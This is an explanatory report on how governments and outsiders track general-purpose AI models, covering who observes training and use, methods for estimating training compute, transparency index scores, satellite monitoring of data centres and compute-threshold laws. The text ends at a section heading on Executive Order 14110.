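# Tracking how general-purpose AI models are trained, deployed and used

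## What there is to observe, and who can see it

Tracking general-purpose AI models means finding out which models exist, how companies trained them, where they run and what people do with them. Governments want this information to enforce rules, notice dangers early and plan economic policy. Researchers want it to study how the technology affects its users. Nearly all of it originates with private organisations, and no single company has all of it. The developer, which trains the model, knows what went into it. The compute provider, which owns the data centre and rents out the chips, knows how long they ran. A downstream developer, which builds a product on someone else's model, may be the only party that knows what the product is for.

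A general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and that firms can build into many different products. *General-purpose AI models*, a guidance page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the European Union's legal definition from Article 3(63) of its AI Act. The definition requires "significant generality" and excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Because generality has no obvious measure, the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act says, as a rule of thumb, that a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text.

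A model is also distinct from the system around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface and web access. The report is a review of the evidence written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

### One model, from training run to final user

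A developer first collects text, images or other data, then cleans and filters it. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer runs this data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer can see everything at this stage, including the sources of the data, the size of the model and the runs that failed. A compute provider can see how much each customer uses, which it has to track because it often bills by the chip-hour, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out. But the chips receive only very low-level instructions, which reveal little about the model. Network traffic can also help the provider distinguish training from serving customers, because a cluster that serves customers needs constant internet traffic, whereas a training cluster typically reads data stored on site.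 Some developers own their data centres, so no outside compute provider sees anything.

In the next stage, post-training, the developer teaches the raw model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, which outsiders see only if the developer chooses or has to share them. Downstream developers also train models further on their own data. Regulators see little of that work because, under the Commission's guidance, a firm that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

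The developer may then use the model in-house, before or without any public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes in-house models that run with fewer safeguards than public versions and with wider permissions, such as reading the company's code or starting new training runs. After a public release, outsiders can learn about a model without the company's cooperation, because users complain, researchers run tests and competitors look closely. In-house use produces none of these signals. The paper contrasts this with nuclear plants, where the US regulator keeps inspectors on site, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols before testing begins. Traffic is probably a weaker clue here too, since a model that serves only employees need not generate a steady flow of outside requests.

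A developer can release a model in an app, through a programming interface (which lets other firms' software send the model requests) or as downloadable weights, and this choice largely determines who keeps the records. If the developer runs the app or interface itself, requests and replies pass through its own systems. It can also sell access through a hosting platform, a service that runs models from several companies, such as Bedrock from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS keeps a copy of each Bedrock model in accounts it controls, and according to its *Data protection* page, the model's developer cannot access the logs or customers' prompts and replies.

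According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page, AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some customers, and keeps flagged traffic to most OpenAI models for the same period. AWS does not share these records with the developers, so Anthropic cannot use them to learn what Bedrock customers ask its models. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can see even less, because the requests go to other people's machines.

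Several companies may stand between the developer of a general-purpose AI model and its final users. *Position is Power* (2025) examines system prompts, the standing instructions that a firm places before the user's input. Each firm in the chain can add its own prompt and see only that one, but the combined prompts shape the model's answer. The user may see none of these prompts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that people may use an application without knowing that it runs on such a model.

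The table below shows what can usually be observed at each stage and who can see it. The last column lists what officials receive or may request under EU or Californian rules.

| Stage | Developer | Compute provider | Hosting platform | Downstream developer | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Data, model size, compute, failed runs | Customer, chip-hours, traffic patterns | Nothing | Nothing | EU: notice of the largest runs |
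| Post-training | Methods, data, internal test results | As above, usually for a smaller job | Nothing, unless it runs the training | Its own modifications | EU: technical documentation on request |
| In-house use | Tasks, permissions and any logs it keeps | Chip-hours, if the developer rents | Nothing | Nothing | California: periodic summaries of risk |
| Release in the developer's app or interface | Accounts, requests, replies | Chip-hours and traffic | Nothing | Its own requests and replies; the developer's documentation | EU: documentation on request; public summary of training data |
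| Release through a hosting platform | On Bedrock, no prompts, replies or logs | Often the same company as the platform | Customer accounts; some requests and replies | Its own requests and replies | As above |
| Release as downloadable weights | No view of copies on other people's machines | Chip-hours of customers who run a copy | Use of the copies it hosts | Everything on its own machines | The weights themselves; little about their use |
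| Other firms' products and their users | Requests that reach its own service, often without their context | Chip-hours | Requests that pass through it | Its product, its users and its own instructions | EU: reports of serious incidents with the most advanced models |

The developer's information advantage is greatest in the upper rows and shrinks after release. A law requiring developers to hand over everything they know would give officials a good picture of training but only incomplete information about how models are used.

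### Training compute and how to calculate it

The size of a training run is the easiest thing in the table to put a number on. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which means a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It is an amount of work, unlike FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip. For most language models a short formula gives a good approximation:

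C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (words or fragments of words). Tokens count each time they pass through the model, so running 61 billion tokens through it 164 times makes D about 10 trillion.

The 6 is the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model computes a prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the network to find how to change the parameters to reduce the error. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, counts the operations for a single layer with n parameters. The forward pass takes 2n operations per token. Calculating how the error depends on the layer's inputs takes another 2n, and calculating how it depends on the layer's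 parameters takes 2n more, for a total of 6n. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reached the same figure by tripling the two operations of the forward pass.

Meta published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024): 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The sum is

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

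and Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵. The agreement means that Meta's three numbers fit together, though an outsider cannot tell from it whether the token count is right. The figure also covers pre-training alone.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. Attention took less than 10% of the total compute in most of the models that the GPT-3 paper analysed. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them N should be the number of active parameters, as in *UberWeb* (2026). Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters for every token, so N is the full 405 billion.

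Someone who knows the hardware can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved (utilisation). The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers of general-purpose models include an example of an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the result is about 10²³ FLOP. For an outsider, utilisation is the least certain of these inputs. If it were 40% rather than 50%, the estimate would fall by a fifth.

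The total depends partly on convention. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private synthetic examples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation used to generate all 100. It does not have to count safety tests, failed experiments, or the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A distilled model can therefore have a modest official total even though much of its ability comes from a large training run counted in another model's total. The Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30%.

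Parameter counts are a poor proxy for training compute. In the Commission's own examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, while one with 600 million took 1.3 × 10²³ because its developer trained it on about eleven times as many tokens. Only the smaller model meets the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model.

### Why outsiders know so little

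Bengio and colleagues distinguish information asymmetries from gaps in scientific understanding. Even if researchers could fully explain how models behave, only developers would know some facts, such as which data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed on internal tests. Companies usually limit what they reveal about training data. Bengio and colleagues accept that protecting intellectual property, a competitive position or the security of a model can be a legitimate reason, but they add that withholding this information can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Filtering training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for example about biological threats, but an auditor who cannot examine the data will struggle to judge how well a developer filtered it.

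Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent scientists cannot repeat the work to check it. Bengio and colleagues also report that leading companies have more capable models in-house than those they offer the public, which leaves outside researchers studying weaker models than the companies have.

AI companies began withholding more information early on. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) notes that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) adds that companies are also likely to be motivated by legal and reputational risks, particularly copyright claims. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, since the same omission can protect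 a trade secret and hide a legal weakness.

Even a fully open developer would leave much unexplained, because knowledge is scattered along the supply chain. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), knowledge of risks stays with individual suppliers, most likely because of confidentiality, and never reaches the firm using the finished system. To address this, the EU requires developers to give downstream developers documentation on a model's intended tasks, technical design, integration requirements and training data, though many open-weight models are exempt. The European Commission holds that these rules ensure sufficient information.

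*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) disputes that. It argues that trade secrets and contracts can restrict access, and that the EU's code of practice for developers largely repeats the Act's limited disclosure lists, which leaves firms to close the gap through written agreements. The critics seem to have the stronger argument about sensitive uses, because documentation good enough to connect a model to a product may fall well short of what an employer needs to show that a hiring tool treats applicants fairly. Scattered information also obstructs regulators: according to *AI Supply Chains* (2025), a product is harder to audit from end to end when many organisations contribute to it separately.

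There is also no agreed unit for measuring use. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists users served, tokens generated, revenue and documented accidents among the things a government might count, and these measures can easily diverge. For example, one automated coding tool running overnight might produce more tokens than a thousand people asking for recipes. For in-house use, it is unclear even what to count. Kwon and Casper describe models that call other models, change the code those models depend on and undergo continual retraining, with no numbered version for an assessor to examine. They also point out that California's law does not define key terms, such as "extensively", in its coverage of in-house use.

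Tracking is also harder across borders because a company may train a model in one country and sell it in a second, and the harm may occur in a third. According to figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China, so most governments are trying to follow models whose developers are based elsewhere. The EU requires foreign developers to appoint a representative inside the Union, but a small country has less bargaining power, and firms can move to avoid stricter rules.

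Public bodies are often ill-equipped to use the information they receive. Bengio and colleagues write that some institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity to engage with AI research, and that major laws take years to pass while the best models improve from month to month. Kwon and Casper point out that the problem is also circular, because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators demand code, data and model weights, but regulators would already have to know which company to ask.

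### The case for government monitoring

The argument that governments should collect this information themselves predates ChatGPT. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone, who worked at a Cambridge research centre, and Clark, who worked at the developer Anthropic, began with a series of unpleasant surprises, including the spread of facial recognition and faked video. Governments had responded by convening experts as each problem came up, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow and too haphazard. They proposed that governments monitor AI using the papers, test scores and datasets that researchers and companies were already producing, much as governments already used inflation figures to guide economic policy. They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about a question, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time.

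Whittlestone and Clark's main example was bias in facial analysis. In 2018 the academic project Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. A year later the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large disparities. Companies keep changing these products, so Whittlestone and Clark wanted continuous audits rather than occasional ones like these. They also wanted governments to run the core of the work, with outside help, so that officials would gain technical skill and depend less on industry.

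They predicted three results if governments did not act. Companies would exploit the lack of measurement to deploy systems that harm third parties. The information gap between governments and industry would widen, and the resulting surprises would lead to hurried, ill-informed laws. Private interests would fund their own measurement, shaped by commercial needs. The prediction of a widening gap has held up best, given OpenAI's silence about GPT-4 and the stronger models that companies now keep in-house. The predictions cannot be tested cleanly, however, because several governments have since adopted part of the remedy, namely disclosure rules and incident reporting.

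The proposal was also milder than many later ones. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to use only information that an ordinary customer could obtain, without privileged access to companies' internal information. They suggested estimating compute from published papers, which worked while developers published the details. Neither papers nor customer access shows how companies use their models in-house or what other customers request.

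Later proposals go further because they serve more demanding purposes. For early warning, *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, arguing that a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Enforcement needs repeated checks, since a system that met a standard at launch may not meet it after an update. Economic policy needs other data, such as figures on which sectors have adopted AI and for which tasks, so that governments can prepare for changes in employment. Researchers need records of real conversations to study how chatbots and AI companions affect their users, and Bengio and colleagues name limited access to such records as an obstacle.

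Privacy is the most obvious objection. It is strongest against collecting conversations and weaker against keeping records of chip-hours. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) outlines an arrangement in which compute providers give regulators high-level usage figures on request and keep detailed records confidential unless enforcement or legal proceedings require them. It also suggests that safety rules could apply only to customers who use large amounts of compute, to limit cost. Companies also object that a regulator's files could expose their trade secrets. The AI Act binds the European Commission to confidentiality, but information could still leak.

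Critics also worry that disclosure could speed up competition between developers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes that openness about the use of AI in AI research might do so, but judges the risk minimal because regulators would gain better oversight. The Ada Lovelace Institute expects the opposite effect between countries, since a government that knows how far its rivals have got has less reason to rush. Neither offers data, and the effect may depend on whether the information is given to a regulator in confidence or published.

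## Public disclosures and outside estimates of training

Companies publish some facts about how they train their models, and outsiders try to estimate the rest from chips, costs, test scores and buildings. Their estimates depend heavily on what the companies disclose. A single published number, such as a token count, can turn a wild guess into a fairly good estimate.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

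The most systematic record of voluntary disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics have compiled since 2023. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose AI model.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what a company must disclose to satisfy it, and an example of an adequate answer. A company earns one point per indicator for publishing the required information, whether or not anyone has checked it.

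Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern the resources that go into a model. Twelve of these are about how the developer acquired its data. They cover, for instance, the five main sources of each kind of data, including licensed data, data from users and synthetic data (text or images that a model generated). Nine more cover compute, including the hardware, the energy it used and how the company divided its computing capacity. The other 66 indicators deal with the model itself and what happens after release, such as how people use it and how it affects the economy.

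In a year-long exercise, Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies each for a report on its practices. Seven submitted one. For another six, the researchers compiled the information themselves. They used AI agents to find documents they might have missed, and read everything the agents retrieved. They also gave companies a chance to clarify their practices and disclose more.

The mean score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies fell into three clusters, with IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaging 78, seven companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic averaging 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaging 15. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and what effects the models have. They disclosed more about test results, but none adequately reported how much its training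 data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model can score well on questions that were in its training data.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Releasing a model's weights does not guarantee openness about how the developer made it. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights but scored only 32 and 26 on the index.

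The companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on training resources as the rest. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. The scores fit that explanation, since the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle.

### Why the mean score fell

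The mean score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell 17 points in 2025. Roughly half of that drop comes from the addition of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which were new to the Index and all scored below the mean. Without them, the 2025 mean would have been about 49. This comparison is still rough because the 2024 mean includes five companies that the 2025 edition does not cover.

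The nine companies scored in both years give a better idea of what changed.

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Rose | Company |
| Writer | Rose | Company |
| Amazon | −2 | Company |
| Google | −6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Fell by less than 10 | Company |
| OpenAI | −14 | Company |
| Meta | −29 | Company |
| Anthropic | −5 | Researchers |
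| Mistral | −37 | Researchers |

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. This could easily have lowered scores, because in 2024 companies used their reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Mistral's result fits this explanation. Anthropic's fits much less well, because Anthropic also stopped submitting a report but lost only 5 points. Meta and OpenAI submitted reports and still lost 29 and 14 points, respectively.

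Wan and colleagues had also rewritten the indicators, adding new topics and requiring more useful detail on several old ones, so a company could publish the same facts as before and earn fewer points. IBM and Writer still improved their scores. Some companies withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP), energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The total scores don't separate the effect of stricter marking from that of greater secrecy, but scoring the 2025 disclosures against the 2024 indicators would. The change in method probably explains much of the fall, though there is little sign that the largest developers became more open.

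The results are also becoming dated. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models on which the scores are based, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Meta's Llama 4. Newer models have since overtaken these. A journal published the study by Wan and colleagues in 2026, but the December 2025 edition is still the latest on the Index's website.

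### Estimating compute from hardware

When a developer keeps its training compute secret, the usual source for an estimate is the database of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021. The database covers more than 3,700 models dating back to 1950. If Epoch AI knows a model's parameters (N) and training tokens (D), it estimates the number of operations (C) with the formula C ≈ 6ND. Otherwise it may work from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page gives a typical range of 30% to 50% for large training runs.

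Llama 3.1 405B offers a way to test the method, because Meta published enough to calculate its compute in both ways. Meta's model card gives 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, a chip with a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. At 40% utilisation, the result is

(30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600) × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This estimate is about 16% above Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵. Meta's figure is within the expected range, which runs from 3.3 × 10²⁵ at 30% utilisation to 5.5 × 10²⁵ at 50%, and matching it exactly would require utilisation of about 35%. Utilisation may have been below the midpoint of Epoch AI's range, or some chip-hours may have been used for work outside pre-training.

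Using the wrong peak speed can cause larger errors than using the wrong utilisation. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Nvidia usually lists speeds in its data sheets that are twice as high as the chip can reach unless it can skip certain zeros. Someone who copied the wrong figure could overestimate the compute fourfold. This is one reason Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can.

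Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each record. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. An estimate counts as confident if, for example, a developer states that it used 30,000 H100s for 45 days. At 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, that comes to about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 1.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Such an estimate would show that the model was above a threshold of 10²⁵ but not whether it was above 10²⁶. If the same information came from a leak or a podcast, Epoch AI would call the estimate likely, and the range would extend below 10²⁵.

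### Inferring compute from cost and test scores

If the number of chips a developer used isn't public, outsiders may still be able to estimate training compute from the cost of training. Dividing that cost by the hourly price of renting a chip gives the number of chip-hours, and the rest of the calculation is the same as before. Epoch AI used this method to estimate Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with prices from the French cloud company Scaleway. The estimates are less precise when companies describe their costs vaguely. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which Epoch AI converted to a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

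The remaining option is to infer compute from how well the model performs. Epoch AI collects standard test scores for models whose compute it knows, and for each test it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute. It then uses each curve to estimate the compute that matches the new model's score, and takes the median across tests. The curves flatten near the top, so once a test becomes easy for the best models, a tiny difference in score can mean a large difference in estimated compute.

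To check the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data one at a time and estimated each model's compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3.1 405B, the estimate was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the true figure was 3.8 × 10²⁵. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

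This check probably makes the method look more accurate than it is, because it covers models from roughly the same period as those used to fit the curves. Training methods keep improving, so a newer model can reach a given score with less compute, and the old curves will then overestimate how much it used. For this reason, Epoch AI did not use test scores to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute. It also excluded reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Part of their performance comes from the extra computation they use for each answer, and researchers cannot separate this from the effect of training using scores alone. Distilled models pose a similar problem, because their scores partly reflect the training of the larger model they learned from.

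There are no standard tests for video generators. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP because viewers preferred their output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which had used slightly less than that amount, and because both companies had plenty of chips. This is a reasonable guess, but a regulator could hardly use it as evidence that a legal duty applied.

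### How many models exceed each threshold

Epoch AI's published list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP contains 33, but it dates from about mid-2025. Epoch AI labels only nine of the estimates "high-precision". It labels 14 low-precision and ten speculative, and gives no compute figure for eight of the speculative ones. It also found 22 models that it believed were below the threshold but could not rule out.

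These details help explain why second-hand counts disagree. Someone who included every doubtful case would get 55 from the same list. Epoch AI also counts the variants of Llama 3.1 405B as one model, but another researcher might count each separately. The date of the count matters even more than these choices, because the number of large models is growing quickly. The total in December 2026 must be higher than 33, since the list predates more than a year of releases.

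Only two models on the list have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI's Grok-3 is estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI names Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating from past trends, it projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

In early December 2026, the highest estimate in the database was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data. The seven largest estimates were all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models, so Anthropic's absence from that group doesn't show that its training runs are smaller. A count based on the database therefore misses the most models at the top of the range, where governments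 most want an accurate count.

### Following data centres from above

Data centres are harder to hide than training runs, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* page describes how its staff find large ones through news reports, company announcements, social media and satellite images. In the images, they look for rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

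Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are detailed enough to show when construction begins and when the roofs go on. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. The fans matter because nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can draw. Epoch AI estimates it with the formula

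IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment such as lights and power supplies. Dividing IT power by the power that each chip and its share of the server need then gives the number of chips.

At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and used a formula to calculate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Most of its results are less accurate, but Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When staff mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the formula produced 1.5 gigawatts, an implausible amount for a building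 of that size. The formula doesn't work for standard AWS data centres because they have no obvious fans outside.

Permits and company documents help correct such mistakes. In the United States, operators normally need an air-quality permit for diesel backup generators, and the application often lists how many there are and the capacity of each. Backup capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak power demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than they would need to run at full power. Plans can also change after a company files them, and local authorities vary in what they publish online.

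Satellite images also show the power stations that some operators build for themselves. Campaign groups that sued xAI in April 2026 believed there were 33 gas turbines at the site in Southaven, Mississippi, that powers its data centres. According to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, the state regulator later confirmed 46. Cleanview's own staff counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. xAI may have installed some of the turbines between the counts.

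These methods now cover a large share of the world's AI chips. When Epoch AI launched its data-centre database in late 2025, the 13 American sites in it held about 15% of global AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put the figure at 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide because Epoch AI has to estimate the world total from chip sales. Some of the missing capacity is at sites smaller than about 100 MW. Commercial alternatives exist, but one of them, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is available only to paying companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

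### Horinger and Colossus 2 compared

In November 2026 Epoch AI applied these methods to Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, began with satellite images of the campus's three zones. The buildings looked nearly identical, but those in the North zone had far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that these buildings were unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. The remaining four buildings had enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

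They then had to establish which buildings were running. Some images showed water vapour above the cooling towers, and others showed coloured "ghosts" around the fans, a sign that the blades were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page adds that cars were parked outside one building. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation. Epoch AI also reduced the power estimate to allow for empty racks, using a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the surrounding district. The estimate for the three operating buildings came to 170 MW.

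Images cannot show which chips are inside a building, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming that chips entered service four months after sale. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an Nvidia H100, and the total was equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

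The comparison site was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, for which the evidence was better. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page, images from September 2025 showed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW. SpaceX's filing for its share sale later described a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 MW. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for both sites and the computing capacity per megawatt calculated from them.

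| | Horinger | Colossus 2 (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| IT power in operation | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Computing capacity, in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| H100-equivalents per MW | about 480 | about 1,180 |
| Chips | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| Estimated capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |

Horinger therefore has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, though uncertainty in the Horinger estimate alone means the figure could be anywhere from 3% to 13%. Horinger has 18% of the power of Colossus 2, but its Huawei chips do less work per watt, so an estimate based on power alone would overstate its relative computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half.

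Estimates of this kind also go out of date within months. Epoch AI found that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI later put Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would reduce Horinger's share to between 5% and 6%.

### Activity that the estimates miss

Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP among recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads. A model that a company has never announced will not appear in these sources. Epoch's database can show that a company has released no model above a certain amount of training compute, but the company may still have trained a larger one for in-house use.

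Even for released models, the estimates may leave out a growing share of the computation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training favours the attempts that score well. Developers rarely publish how many attempts they generated, and these don't appear in the token count for pre-training. Synthetic data raises the same difficulty. The European Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2N operations, while training on one takes about 6N. If the same model does both and the examples are equally long, the developer uses 20N operations on generation and 6N on training for each token in the final dataset. Applying C ≈ 6ND to that dataset would count less than a quarter of the total.

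An estimate based on chip-hours could include all of this if the developer reported the hours for every stage. A breakdown into pre-training, reinforcement learning and data generation would be even more useful, but it would also show competitors how a developer divides its budget, so few companies are likely to volunteer it. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where companies reveal least, and suggest that governments consider whether to intervene.

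Satellite images capture the chips behind unreleased models, but they can't show what those chips are doing. A data centre's cooling fans run whether it is training a new model, running experiments or answering customers' requests. It is often unclear whose work the chips are doing, too. For example, Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI division all use Colossus 2, which outsiders know from company announcements and SpaceX's filing. Satellite images can't show how the three divide the site's capacity.

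A site's capacity sets an upper limit on what its owner could train there, but the limit is very high. If every chip at Colossus 2 in August 2026 had worked on one training run with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, the site would have matched the estimated compute of GPT-6 Astra in about twelve days. Horinger, even at half its 8-bit speed, could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in less than four days. Training runs of that size could start and finish between two satellite images with no visible change to the building.

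## Reports to governments triggered by training compute

Governments that can require developers to report to them do not need to estimate training compute from chips and cooling fans. Since 2023, the United States, the EU, three American states and South Korea have introduced legal duties that begin when training compute reaches a set amount, called a compute threshold. Some of these duties require a developer to tell the government that a model exists, while others mainly require it to publish documents.

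### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers wanted a trigger that developers could calculate early and that would not apply to small firms. Training compute meets these requirements fairly well. A developer that has chosen a model's size and number of training tokens can calculate the total before training starts. For Llama 3.1 405B the total was about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the run passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP when it was about 26% complete.

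Runs of this size are also expensive. At 40% utilisation and an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and 10²⁶ FLOP about $140 million. A university laboratory is unlikely to cross either threshold by accident. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who defended compute thresholds in a 2024 paper, add that compute correlates with a model's capabilities and that outsiders can verify how much was used.

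The specific numbers are harder to justify. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) finds no strong technical basis for them and points out that no model on the market had reached 10²⁶ FLOP when the Biden administration chose that figure in 2023. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, most state bills then took that figure as their reference point, and the negotiators of the EU's AI Act used it as a benchmark but settled on a lower one.

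### Executive Order 14110

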